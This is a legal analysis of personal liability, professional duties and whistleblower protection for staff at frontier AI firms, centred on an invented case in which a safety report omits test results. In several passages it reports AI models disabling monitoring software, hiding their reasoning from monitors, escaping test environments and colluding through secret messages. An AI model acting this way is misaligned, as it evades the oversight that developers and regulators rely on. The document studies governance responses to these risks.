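# Enforcing AI regulation against individual engineers: personal liability, professional duties and whistleblower protection in AI firms

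## Whom AI rules bind: companies, managers and engineers

Most laws on artificial intelligence regulate companies. In California and the European Union, a company that trains one of the most powerful AI models must assess it for certain dangers, disclose results and report serious incidents to the authorities. Similar laws in New York and Illinois begin to apply in January 2027. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine. But the people who run the tests and write the reports are employees, with managers, deadlines and salaries. In other industries, the law often applies to such people directly. It may punish them, make a named manager answerable for part of a firm, require a professional licence, or protect workers who report danger. Whether AI needs similar rules depends on what the present ones leave to the company and on what different people inside the company know.

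### How the main laws assign their duties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, places its duties on a "frontier developer". The enacted text (GovBuddy's *SB 53*) defines this as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties and all the fines apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Very few companies qualify. In January 2026, the legal research institute LawAI could name only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one (*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*). The list has probably grown since.

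Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists four main duties for large developers. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which broadly means the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Before or when they release a new model, they must publish a safety report that summarises their risk assessments and the results. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and they must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The Act also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state Attorney General can sue for the penalty. According to an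 analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments to the bill added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows the Californian model, including its thresholds. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the legislature similarly cut both maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU's AI Act sets a lower computing threshold for its safety duties and allows much higher maximum fines, which the European Commission's *Article 101* page sets out.

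| Law | Who owes the duties | Who enforces | Largest fine | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers above 10^26 operations; fines only where revenue exceeds $500 million | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | As in California | State Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
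| AI Act (EU) | Providers of general-purpose models; safety duties generally above 10^25 operations | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2026 |

On a literal reading, an individual could owe these duties. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines "person" to include an individual, and the European Commission's *Article 3* defines "provider" to include natural as well as legal persons. In practice, almost no individual could pay for such a training run, and an engineer who carries one out does so on the company's behalf. New York requires each large developer to give the state the names of three contact people, but their job is to receive the government's questions, and they aren't responsible for the company's conduct.

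### From training run to release

Companies organise the work differently, but senior leaders generally decide what to train and how much computing power to use, while research engineers write the code, prepare the data and monitor the training run. These engineers are often the first to see odd behaviour, but few could halt a run on their own authority.

An evaluation team then tests the model. It might check whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer systems or evade the software that monitors it. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, has compared the American laws with the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release and, where security allows, access to versions with few safeguards. Companies should also bring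 in external evaluators for most new frontier models under the Code. Evaluators choose and score the tests, but someone else normally decides whether a bad score is acceptable.

More people work on the safety report. Evaluators supply the findings, managers condense them, and lawyers and communications staff edit the text. SB 53 lets the company redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security if it describes and justifies the redactions where it can and keeps the unredacted material for five years. Perhaps nobody compares the whole report with the test records before the company publishes it.

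Executives decide whether to release a model, and they weigh customers and competitors as well as test results. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it reviews risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model, but lets the company choose who decides. The EU's Code goes a little further by requiring signatories to set out how they allocate responsibility for risk internally. So an executive who approves a release may have read only a summary of a summary of the test results, and the people who know those results best usually have little say in the decision.

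### An invented case

Joan is an engineer on the evaluation team of a large frontier developer in California. In March her team tests whether a new model will switch off the software that monitors it, and in 11 of 200 trials it does. The team enters this in the internal test record. In May, three days before the planned release, the company publishes its safety report and files a longer version with the EU's AI Office. Both versions contain the sentence "Tests for loss of control raised no significant concern" and omit the 11 trials. Joan notices the same evening. She doesn't know who took the result out, or why. Nobody has been harmed, and the release is going ahead.

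It isn't obvious that anyone has broken the law. SB 53 requires only a summary of results, and a summary always omits something. The company also didn't have to report the 11 trials as a critical safety incident, because the definition excludes deceptive behaviour that an evaluation was designed to bring out. The safety report was therefore the main way the public might have learned of the result. If its statement about "no significant concern" is materially misleading, and the company can't show that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, the Attorney General could sue the company.

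Such a case would be civil. In a civil case, a claimant or public authority usually asks for money or a court order, and in an American court it normally has to show only that its account is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a human defendant may face prison. EU fines under the AI Act are administrative, which means the Commission imposes them itself and the company can challenge them in court. None of the three laws in the table makes Joan or her managers criminally liable for the omission. However, some bills elsewhere would punish individuals, and general laws such as those on fraud still apply to people who lie.

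Liability depends heavily on the mental state of whoever removed the result. Lawyers roughly rank the possibilities by degree of fault. The lowest level is strict liability, which requires no fault, so the missing result is enough. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. An editor who lost the paragraph while merging two drafts, and never checked the text against the test record, may have been negligent. A manager who suspected that the result was sound and cut it without looking into it was reckless, because she saw a serious risk and took it. If she was sure that the result was sound and that readers would get a false picture, she acted with knowledge. If she wanted to give them a false picture, she acted with intent. Each level is harder to prove than the one before, since it requires evidence of what one person was thinking.

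The existing laws require relatively little proof of fault. The Commission can fine a provider for negligent as well as intentional breaches. SB 53 specifies no mental state for failing to publish a compliant report, and its exception for misleading statements does not protect a company whose staff were sincere but careless.

The company also cannot easily escape liability by blaming the editor. Under the ordinary rule of vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work. The RAISE Act does preserve a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. That clause probably matters most where an outsider misused the model. A company could still use it to blame an employee, even if the argument did little good in court.

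Joan's position is weaker than her employer's. In nearly every American state, employment is "at will", so a company can dismiss a worker for any reason, or none, unless a law or contract forbids it. If she becomes a whistleblower, meaning an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, her employer might retaliate by dismissing, demoting or threatening her. SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain staff for certain reports.

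### Reasons for reaching individuals

The first reason is that insiders see dangers that regulators can't. The clearest recent evidence is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November that draws on more than two dozen sources. According to these sources, many employees of the two companies no longer believe that their strongest internal models can be safely released. They say the models have been hard, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced have hidden their reasoning or produced cover stories for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want companies to stop training new models. These accounts show staff forming judgements from evidence that outsiders don't have, though they don't establish that any particular model is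 dangerous.

Regulators are much less well placed than AI companies to spot problems early. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The Commission has had the power to evaluate models and restrict their sale since August, but its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire in September, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Brookings' *What is California's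 AI safety law?* describes whistleblower protection as a way to get early warnings from the organisations closest to the most advanced AI.

The dependence on insiders could grow if the companies keep future frontier models for internal use, which Mills also found them debating. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." SB 53 requires the public safety report only when a developer makes a model available to a third party. For a model kept internal, the state receives a confidential periodic summary and the public receives nothing.

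The second reason is financial. For a company that only just counts as large, with revenue of $500 million a year, a $1 million penalty equals about 17 hours of revenue. For one with $50 billion, it equals about ten minutes. Several violations would cost more, and the European maximum for the larger company would be $1.5 billion, which no board would ignore. Even then, the company pays and its shareholders bear the loss. The executive who kept to the release date may lose nothing, and may gain if the release raises the value of her shares. Employees told Mills that they fear executives will choose profits over safety. The companies answered that they are prepared to slow down. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic to training it had already delayed for security reasons. The report documents the employees' fear but does not show an executive overriding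 a test result. Whether or not the fear is justified, a fine on the company does little to address it.

### Reasons against

The most obvious difficulty with holding individuals liable is that a safety report has no single author. In Joan's company, one person ran the trials, another summarized the results, a third edited the text and a fourth approved the release. Each may have acted acceptably given what they knew. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and it is an argument for leaving liability with the company, which carried out all four steps.

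If the law still requires an individual to be held liable, the wrong person may be blamed. The document's history shows who edited it, but not which executive made it clear in a meeting that the date would not move. Personal liability could then fall on junior staff and give the company a scapegoat. A rule that named the responsible executive in advance would reduce this danger, though that executive might know less about the test than anyone on Joan's team.

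Personal liability could also make safety jobs harder to fill. Skilled AI researchers can often choose between employers and between countries. If testing a model carries a risk of prosecution and making it more capable does not, some will choose capability work, and safety teams will lose people they need. Nobody knows how many would leave, and companies have reason to exaggerate the threat.

The objection most relevant to the present laws is that staff who expect a prosecutor to read their notes may write fewer of them, or settle awkward questions by phone. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act all rely on companies writing down what they find. Joan spotted the omission because her team had recorded 11 bad trials, and she could compare that record with the published report.

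## Laws and bills that punish individuals for how AI is built

Whoever removed the 11 trials from the report in Joan's case would face no criminal charge under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's AI Act. A bill before the US Congress, however, could expose many of the people who build advanced models to prison. Older laws on data, fraud, exports and trade secrets already apply to individual engineers and executives, though mostly for reasons other than the danger of what they build.

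### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) in September 2026. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment (Stan, 2026, *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*). It would make building or deploying either kind illegal. It would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell such systems. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would also have to submit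 plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

For individual staff, the most far-reaching part of the bill is its ban on systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, and any one of them brings a system under the ban. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, reports that the first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly speed it up, and that another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call names three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. A 3 September announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also mentions systems that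 subvert shutdown commands.

No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside a company. The criminal penalties apply even if the model has harmed no one. They cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so knowingly taking a serious risk could be enough.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison and companies with a "corporate death penalty", according to the summary by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar. That phrase usually means dissolving a company or ending its right to operate. The penalties would also apply to attempts. The new department would enforce the ban, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Federal prosecutors would presumably bring criminal charges, as they do under other federal laws.

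### Who could go to prison

Suppose a junior engineer writes training code for a model that turns out to speed up AI research greatly. A prosecutor could easily show that she committed the forbidden act, because she helped to develop the model. Her defence would be that she didn't know of the risk. That defence might work for someone who prepared data and never saw a test result. It would be harder to make for an engineer at a company that has made automated research a public goal. OpenAI did so in October 2025, when it said it hoped to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

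A technician at the cloud company that hosts the model faces less legal risk. Renting out computers isn't one of the four forbidden acts, although a prosecutor could argue that a company storing the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) possesses the model. The technician himself would more likely be charged with aiding the crime. Federal law on aiding generally requires a person to intend to help and to know the facts that make the conduct criminal, so he would probably not be liable if he knew nothing of the model's abilities.

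A board member who votes for the training budget isn't spending her own money, but a prosecutor could argue that she caused the company to fund the system. The case against her might be stronger than the case against the engineer if she had seen the full test results, but it might fail if she had seen only a summary that left out the bad trials. She would be much more exposed under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which allows courts to convict a manager without proof of knowledge.

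Joan and her team are in an awkward position too. A model that switches off the software monitoring it arguably deceives humans. Once the evaluators have recorded this behaviour, anyone who reads the record and continues with the model may be reckless, but a company that never ran the test could plead ignorance. The bill could therefore reward people for not testing. The sponsors' plan partly addresses this by having the new department monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage, but the department would have to be good at finding them without the company's help.

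### The dispute over the bill

The sponsors argue that companies are losing control of their systems and have not kept their promises to stop. Their September announcement says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta recently acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. In OpenAI's case, more than 1,000 AI agents reached the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement also quotes earlier pledges by the three companies to pause or halt development if their safeguards fell behind, and says none of them has taken meaningful steps to honour these pledges. Casar told reporters that relying on voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry."

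This is a strong argument for binding rules but a weaker one for imprisoning staff, because the companies made and broke the promises, and the sponsors do not say which individuals should have acted differently. The sponsors say the 20-year maximum resembles existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

American nuclear law is harsher. Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon without authority faces at least 25 years in prison. But the Act requires knowledge, and an atomic weapon is fairly well defined. The comparison supports a long sentence for someone who sets out to build something that could kill millions, and gives much less support to convicting someone who knew only that a model might have a forbidden trait.

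Schlangen's main objection in Reason is that existing models have such traits. He quotes the sponsors' press release, in which they say that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. He also cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. He concedes that it is debatable whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

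He seems to be right on this point. The ban on superintelligence itself may have a similar problem. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, the sponsors' first summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and on the day they announced the bill, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's new model Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence. By the time the bill was introduced, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described a system that "exceeds" human ability, which is somewhat narrower.

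The sponsors could reply that they mean to cover current models, since those are what alarmed them. They also envisage removing dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to make a model comply. That could work for knowledge about weapons, but it is hard to see how a company could remove the ability to speed up AI research without also making the model a worse programmer. Because the bill bans possession, it might also apply to someone who had only downloaded an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can copy.

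Vague wording matters more in a criminal law than in most other laws. American courts can strike down an offence if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and a definition that depends on what a trait "could lead to" is open to that challenge.

Schlangen also objects that the penalties extend to recklessness. Criminal law often punishes recklessness, and in many American states a reckless killing is manslaughter, but manslaughter requires a death. Under this bill an engineer could be guilty because she knew of a risk that her model had a trait which might, in some later model, lead to superintelligence. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that further training will produce a listed trait, and trains the model to find out, that might be reckless, but it is also close to what safety researchers do. If Congress required knowledge instead, executives could not easily escape liability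 by staying ignorant, because American courts generally treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as though she knew it.

Some people who could go to prison under the bill support it. Cappelletti quotes endorsements from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself. Both praised the ban on superintelligence, but neither discussed the penalties. Other people who want stricter regulation are less convinced. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) favours an AI agency and perhaps a pause of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, gave the sponsors credit but asked for "a more measured approach".

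The bill has little chance in the present Republican-controlled Congress. For the next Congress, Casar is now discussing a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and he hopes for some Republican votes. Representative Ro Khanna has announced plans to propose a temporary ban on recursive self-improvement as part of a wider package, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). The effect on engineers would depend largely on how the term is defined, and Schlangen points out that the Sanders-Casar bill uses it once and never defines it.

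### Other bills

An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without complying with a federal evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy. Developers would have to give the Energy Secretary their code, training data and model weights on request, according to a critical article in Reason (2025). The text on congress.wiki applies the ban to any "person" and sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation. The penalty clause does not mention intent or any other mental state. "Person" could include an individual, but hardly any individual could pay such a fine for long, so in practice the bill would regulate companies, much as SB 53 does, but with far larger fines.

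In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI has worked with a parliamentary lawyer on its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, which would prohibit superintelligence and restrict its precursors. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a private member's bill with the same aims, which would create new criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment. The forbidden systems are those that could seriously damage national security because they can displace or circumvent the human authorities in charge. That definition concerns what a system could do to the state, so a model that merely writes good code would probably fall outside it. Private members' bills very rarely become law without government support.

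### China's fines on responsible staff

China already fines individuals under its laws on data and network security. Its 2023 rules on generative AI rely on those laws for penalties. Violations include failing to secure a network, leaking personal data and collecting it unlawfully. When a company breaks the rules, regulators can fine the manager directly in charge and "other directly responsible personnel", a phrase broad enough to include an engineer.

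Chinese authorities don't have to prove what a person was thinking in order to punish her. Under the general law on administrative penalties, she normally escapes punishment only if she proves that she was not at fault. For serious violations of the Personal Information Protection Law, an individual can be fined up to 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000) and may also be temporarily banned from senior posts. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, allows the same maximum fine when a failure has especially serious consequences. The Cyberspace Administration of China is the main enforcer, alongside the police and other ministries.

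In the best-known case, the Cyberspace Administration fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan in July 2022 for violations that included unlawfully collecting passengers' data. It also fined the chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Liu Qing, 1 million yuan each. The two wealthy executives could easily afford this, but the same fine could exceed a year's pay for an ordinary engineer. The regulator's choice to fine the two most senior people suggests that the wide wording need not always lead to junior staff taking the blame, though one prominent case can't show how regulators treat staff at smaller firms.

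These laws give people in China some protection against careless handling of their data and also help the state control information. They barely address whether a model could escape monitoring or help someone build a weapon. If Joan's company were Chinese, leaving 11 trials out of a safety report would not obviously break these laws.

### Lying about safety

American law has no specific crime of publishing a misleading AI safety report, so a prosecutor would have to use general laws. Under the federal false-statement law, federal prosecutors can charge anyone who knowingly and wilfully lies to the federal government about a material fact or uses a scheme to conceal one. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison.

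Joan's company sent neither version of its report to a federal agency, so the law probably wouldn't apply. It might apply if the company had also given the report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. Even then, the prosecutor would have trouble, because leaving something out is generally a crime only if the person had a duty to disclose it, and a manager could defend the words "no significant concern" as her honest opinion of 11 failures in 200 trials.

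Fraud law carries heavier penalties, and wire fraud and securities fraud can each bring 20 years in prison. Wire fraud means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, and securities fraud means deceiving investors. Anyone who takes part can be guilty, including the person who drafts the false statement, if the prosecutor proves intent to defraud. Federal prosecutors have used fraud charges against employees of Volkswagen and Boeing. In April 2025 they charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with telling investors that AI completed purchases when, according to the indictment, workers in the Philippines made them by hand.

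A manager who cut Joan's result to keep a round of investment on track might be guilty of fraud if the result would have mattered to investors, but probably wouldn't be if she cut it to avoid a public argument. Fraud law protects people whose money or property the liar was after, so it doesn't cover someone who lives near a laboratory and has bought nothing from the company. It sometimes covers customers. In 2022, a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients, who had been sold unreliable tests. A second jury convicted her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, of both.

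### Export controls and stolen secrets

Export controls forbid people to send certain chips, software and technical knowledge abroad without a licence. Telling a foreign colleague about controlled technology can count as an export even if both people are in California. Some rules forbid "US persons", including American citizens and permanent residents wherever they work, to support certain foreign military and chip-making activities. The rules define support to include taking a job that the person knows may assist a restricted activity. After the US government extended these rules in October 2022 to advanced chip-making in China, several companies told their American staff there to stop work.

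The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can impose civil fines of more than $370,000 per violation of export controls without proving fault. If the violation was wilful, federal prosecutors can seek up to 20 years in prison. In May 2025 the Bureau warned that helping to train an AI model for Chinese military intelligence could require a licence. An American engineer can therefore break the law by working for certain employers without a licence. But if she builds an equally dangerous model in the United States and her company publishes the weights, export controls will generally not apply, because they exclude most published software and technology.

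Trade-secret law has produced the most prominent conviction of an AI engineer so far. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 files about the chips and software Google used to train AI models. He pasted material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted it to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Meanwhile, he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founding another. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

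Anyone can commit trade secret theft or economic espionage, not only employees. For trade secret theft, prosecutors must show that the accused meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew that the theft would harm the owner. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison per count. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years and requires that the accused intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. Someone in Joan's position who gave the test record to a regulator would not fit that description. A separate provision also protects confidential reports of suspected crimes to officials, though she might still hesitate to copy a file.

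### Suing the founders

Injured people can sue individuals without waiting for a prosecutor. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after becoming deeply attached to a chatbot made by Character Technologies. In October 2024 she sued the start-up, its two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. She alleged that the founders had left Google to release technology that Google considered too risky, and that the product was defective and carelessly designed.

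Under American law, a person who works for a company can still be liable for a wrong she committed or directed. The claimant must show that the individual took part and, in a negligence claim, that she failed to take reasonable care. A claim for a defective product may not require proof of fault. The remedy is damages, which the claimant must sue for, usually with a lawyer who takes a share of any money recovered.

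In May 2025 the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let most of the claims go ahead, and treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the founders were personally at fault. In August 2025 the parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as ten employees whom they could not yet identify. Such employees may never pay anything themselves, since California generally requires employers to cover losses that staff incur in doing their jobs, but being sued over a child's death could still frighten an engineer.

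### The public and the company's secrets

Injury law does more than any other law now in force to protect the public from a badly built model, but suits normally begin after somebody has been hurt. Fraud law protects investors and some customers, China's laws protect personal data, and export controls protect national security, mainly against foreign rivals. Trade-secret law protects the company. Ding faces a long prison term under it for copying files, while whoever deleted Joan's result from a public safety report may have committed no crime.

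Some of this difference is defensible. Ding's uploads left a clear trail, and few people would dispute that he shouldn't have made them, whereas reasonable evaluators might disagree about 11 trials out of 200. Protecting secrets can also protect the public, because a thief who steals a dangerous model may remove its safeguards. But these reasons don't explain why an individual should be able to lie deliberately about a serious danger without breaking the law. An offence limited to knowingly falsifying the results of a required safety test would fill much of the gap. It would be far narrower than the Sanders-Casar bill, and an engineer could easily tell whether she was committing it.

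| Law or bill | Forbidden act | Who can commit it | Mental state | Heaviest personal penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a banned system | Any person | Recklessness or worse | 20 years in prison | New Department of AI; federal prosecutors |
| S. 2938 (bill) | Deploying advanced AI outside the federal evaluation programme | Any person; in practice, developers | None in the penalty clause | Fine of at least $1 million a day | Department of Energy runs the programme |
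| Chinese data and cybersecurity laws | Failing to protect data or networks | Directly responsible managers and staff | Fault presumed | Fine of 1 million yuan; temporary ban from senior posts | Cyberspace Administration, police and other ministries |
| US false-statement law | Lying to the federal government | Any person | Knowing and wilful | Normally 5 years in prison | Federal prosecutors |
| US wire and securities fraud | Deceiving people for money or property, or deceiving investors | Any person | Intent to defraud | Generally 20 years in prison | Federal prosecutors |
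| US export controls | Exporting or giving restricted support without a licence | Any person; some rules bind only US persons | None for civil fines; wilful for crimes | 20 years in prison | Bureau of Industry and Security; federal prosecutors |
| US trade-secret law | Stealing confidential business information | Any person | Knowledge and intent | 10 years in prison per count; 15 for economic espionage | Federal prosecutors |
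| US injury suits | Causing harm through carelessness or a defective product | Companies and people who took part | Negligence; sometimes none | Damages | Injured people and their families |

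## Making a named manager answer for a company's failure

To convict someone over Joan's missing result, a prosecutor would have to find out who removed it and what that person was thinking, which is hard when several people shaped the report. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980, and he doubted both of the usual solutions. Spreading the blame among everybody means in practice that nobody bears it, while putting all of it on the person at the top may make her answer for something she neither knew about nor could have stopped.

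Legislators have often held senior managers responsible anyway, and have tried to make this fairer by telling them in advance what they must answer for. A court can then ask whether a manager did her job, which is usually easier than tracing a deleted paragraph. American food and drug law, American rules on company accounts and British banking law all work roughly this way, but they require very different degrees of fault.

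### Convicting a manager who didn't know

The harshest version is the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). The Buffalo Pharmacal Company bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to other states. Prosecutors charged the company and its president, Dotterweich, with shipping mislabelled and adulterated drugs. The jury couldn't agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich on all three counts.

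An appeals court overturned the conviction because it held that only the company was a "person" subject to prosecution. The U.S. Supreme Court restored it by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that a company can act only through people, so everyone with "a responsible share" in the forbidden shipment is guilty, whether or not they knew of any wrongdoing. The majority admitted that this could cause hardship, but preferred to put the risk on people who could at least inform themselves rather than on a public that could not. It left prosecutors, judges and juries to decide which employees have a responsible share. Justice Murphy, dissenting, pointed out that nobody had shown that Dotterweich knew of the shipments. He argued that if Congress wanted people convicted because of their position, it should have to say so plainly.

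The doctrine took its present form in the prosecution of Park, the president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 874 shops. In late 1971, inspectors found a rodent infestation in Acme's Baltimore food warehouse. The Food and Drug Administration had written to Park in April 1970 about similar conditions in Philadelphia. It wrote again about Baltimore. When inspectors returned in March 1972, the warehouse was cleaner but still had rodents. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park did not. He testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates", that a vice-president had assured him someone was dealing with the problem, and that he didn't believe he could have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

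In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodent contamination of food in a Baltimore warehouse. Under the federal food and drug law, prosecutors must show that a manager's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. They needn't show that he knew of it or took part. Managers must look for violations and correct them, but their main duty is to set up measures that prevent them. Park said he had relied on dependable subordinates, but an earlier letter from the Food and Drug Administration had told him of insanitary conditions at the company's Philadelphia warehouse. Mostly the same people handled sanitation in both cities, so he had reason to doubt them.

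A manager can still argue that he was "powerless" to prevent the violation, which lawyers call the impossibility defence. If he produces some evidence for it, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. An executive whose board had refused to pay for repairs might succeed, but one who simply trusted the wrong subordinate probably wouldn't.

Penalties have occasionally been much heavier than Park's $250 fine. In 2007 three Purdue Pharma executives pleaded guilty as responsible officers to misdemeanours over the company's misleading marketing of its painkiller OxyContin, and paid $34.5 million between them. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison terms for Austin and Peter DeCoster, whose egg company had caused a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors hadn't shown that either man knew the eggs were contaminated.

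This doctrine would suit AI duties that are easy to check better than those that call for judgement. Checking whether a company has published a safety report is as easy as checking for signs of rodents. But it would be harsh to convict a manager, without proof of fault, for misjudging how worrying Joan's 11 trials were. For now, the doctrine can't be used to enforce the main AI laws, because it requires a criminal offence and they don't create one.

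### Signing for the accounts

Congress chose a milder approach after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, where senior executives claimed not to have known what their finance staff were doing. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify every annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's position. They also take responsibility for the internal procedures that produce the figures and confirm that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in those procedures and any fraud by staff with a significant role in them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces these requirements in civil cases.

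Section 906 adds criminal penalties of up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine for an officer who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules, and up to 20 years and $5 million for one who does so wilfully. Unlike in Park, an officer who didn't know is innocent. The signature mainly makes it harder for an officer to claim ignorance. Many chief executives also ask the managers below them to sign similar certificates, which leaves a record of who vouched for what.

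Even so, knowledge can be hard to prove. Richard Scrushy, the chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first to stand trial under the Act, after the company overstated its profits by billions of dollars. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and several testified that he had known about the fraud, but the jury acquitted him in 2005.

A legislator could easily require a signed certificate with an AI safety report. New York's Department of Financial Services already requires something similar for cybersecurity at the firms it regulates. Each year, a firm's most senior executive and its security chief must sign a statement either that the firm materially complied with the rules or that it didn't, with an explanation of where it fell short. The second option seems sensible, because without it the signers at a firm that hadn't complied could only lie or miss the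 deadline.

The wording of the certification would matter a great deal. If an executive at Joan's company certified that the report was accurate "to my knowledge", she would be safe as long as nobody had told her about the 11 trials. If she had to certify that someone had compared the report with the test record and given her a list of the results missing from the report, she couldn't sign without either seeing the omission or lying about the check.

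### Dividing up a bank

Britain created its Senior Managers Regime after the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission had concluded in 2013 that senior bankers knew they would not be punished for what they could not see, and "promptly donned the blindfolds". The regime began with banks in 2016 and now covers most regulated financial firms. For each senior manager, the firm gives regulators a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business she answers for. Larger firms also draw up a map showing how these responsibilities fit together, so that none is left unassigned. Regulators have normally had to approve the manager before she starts.

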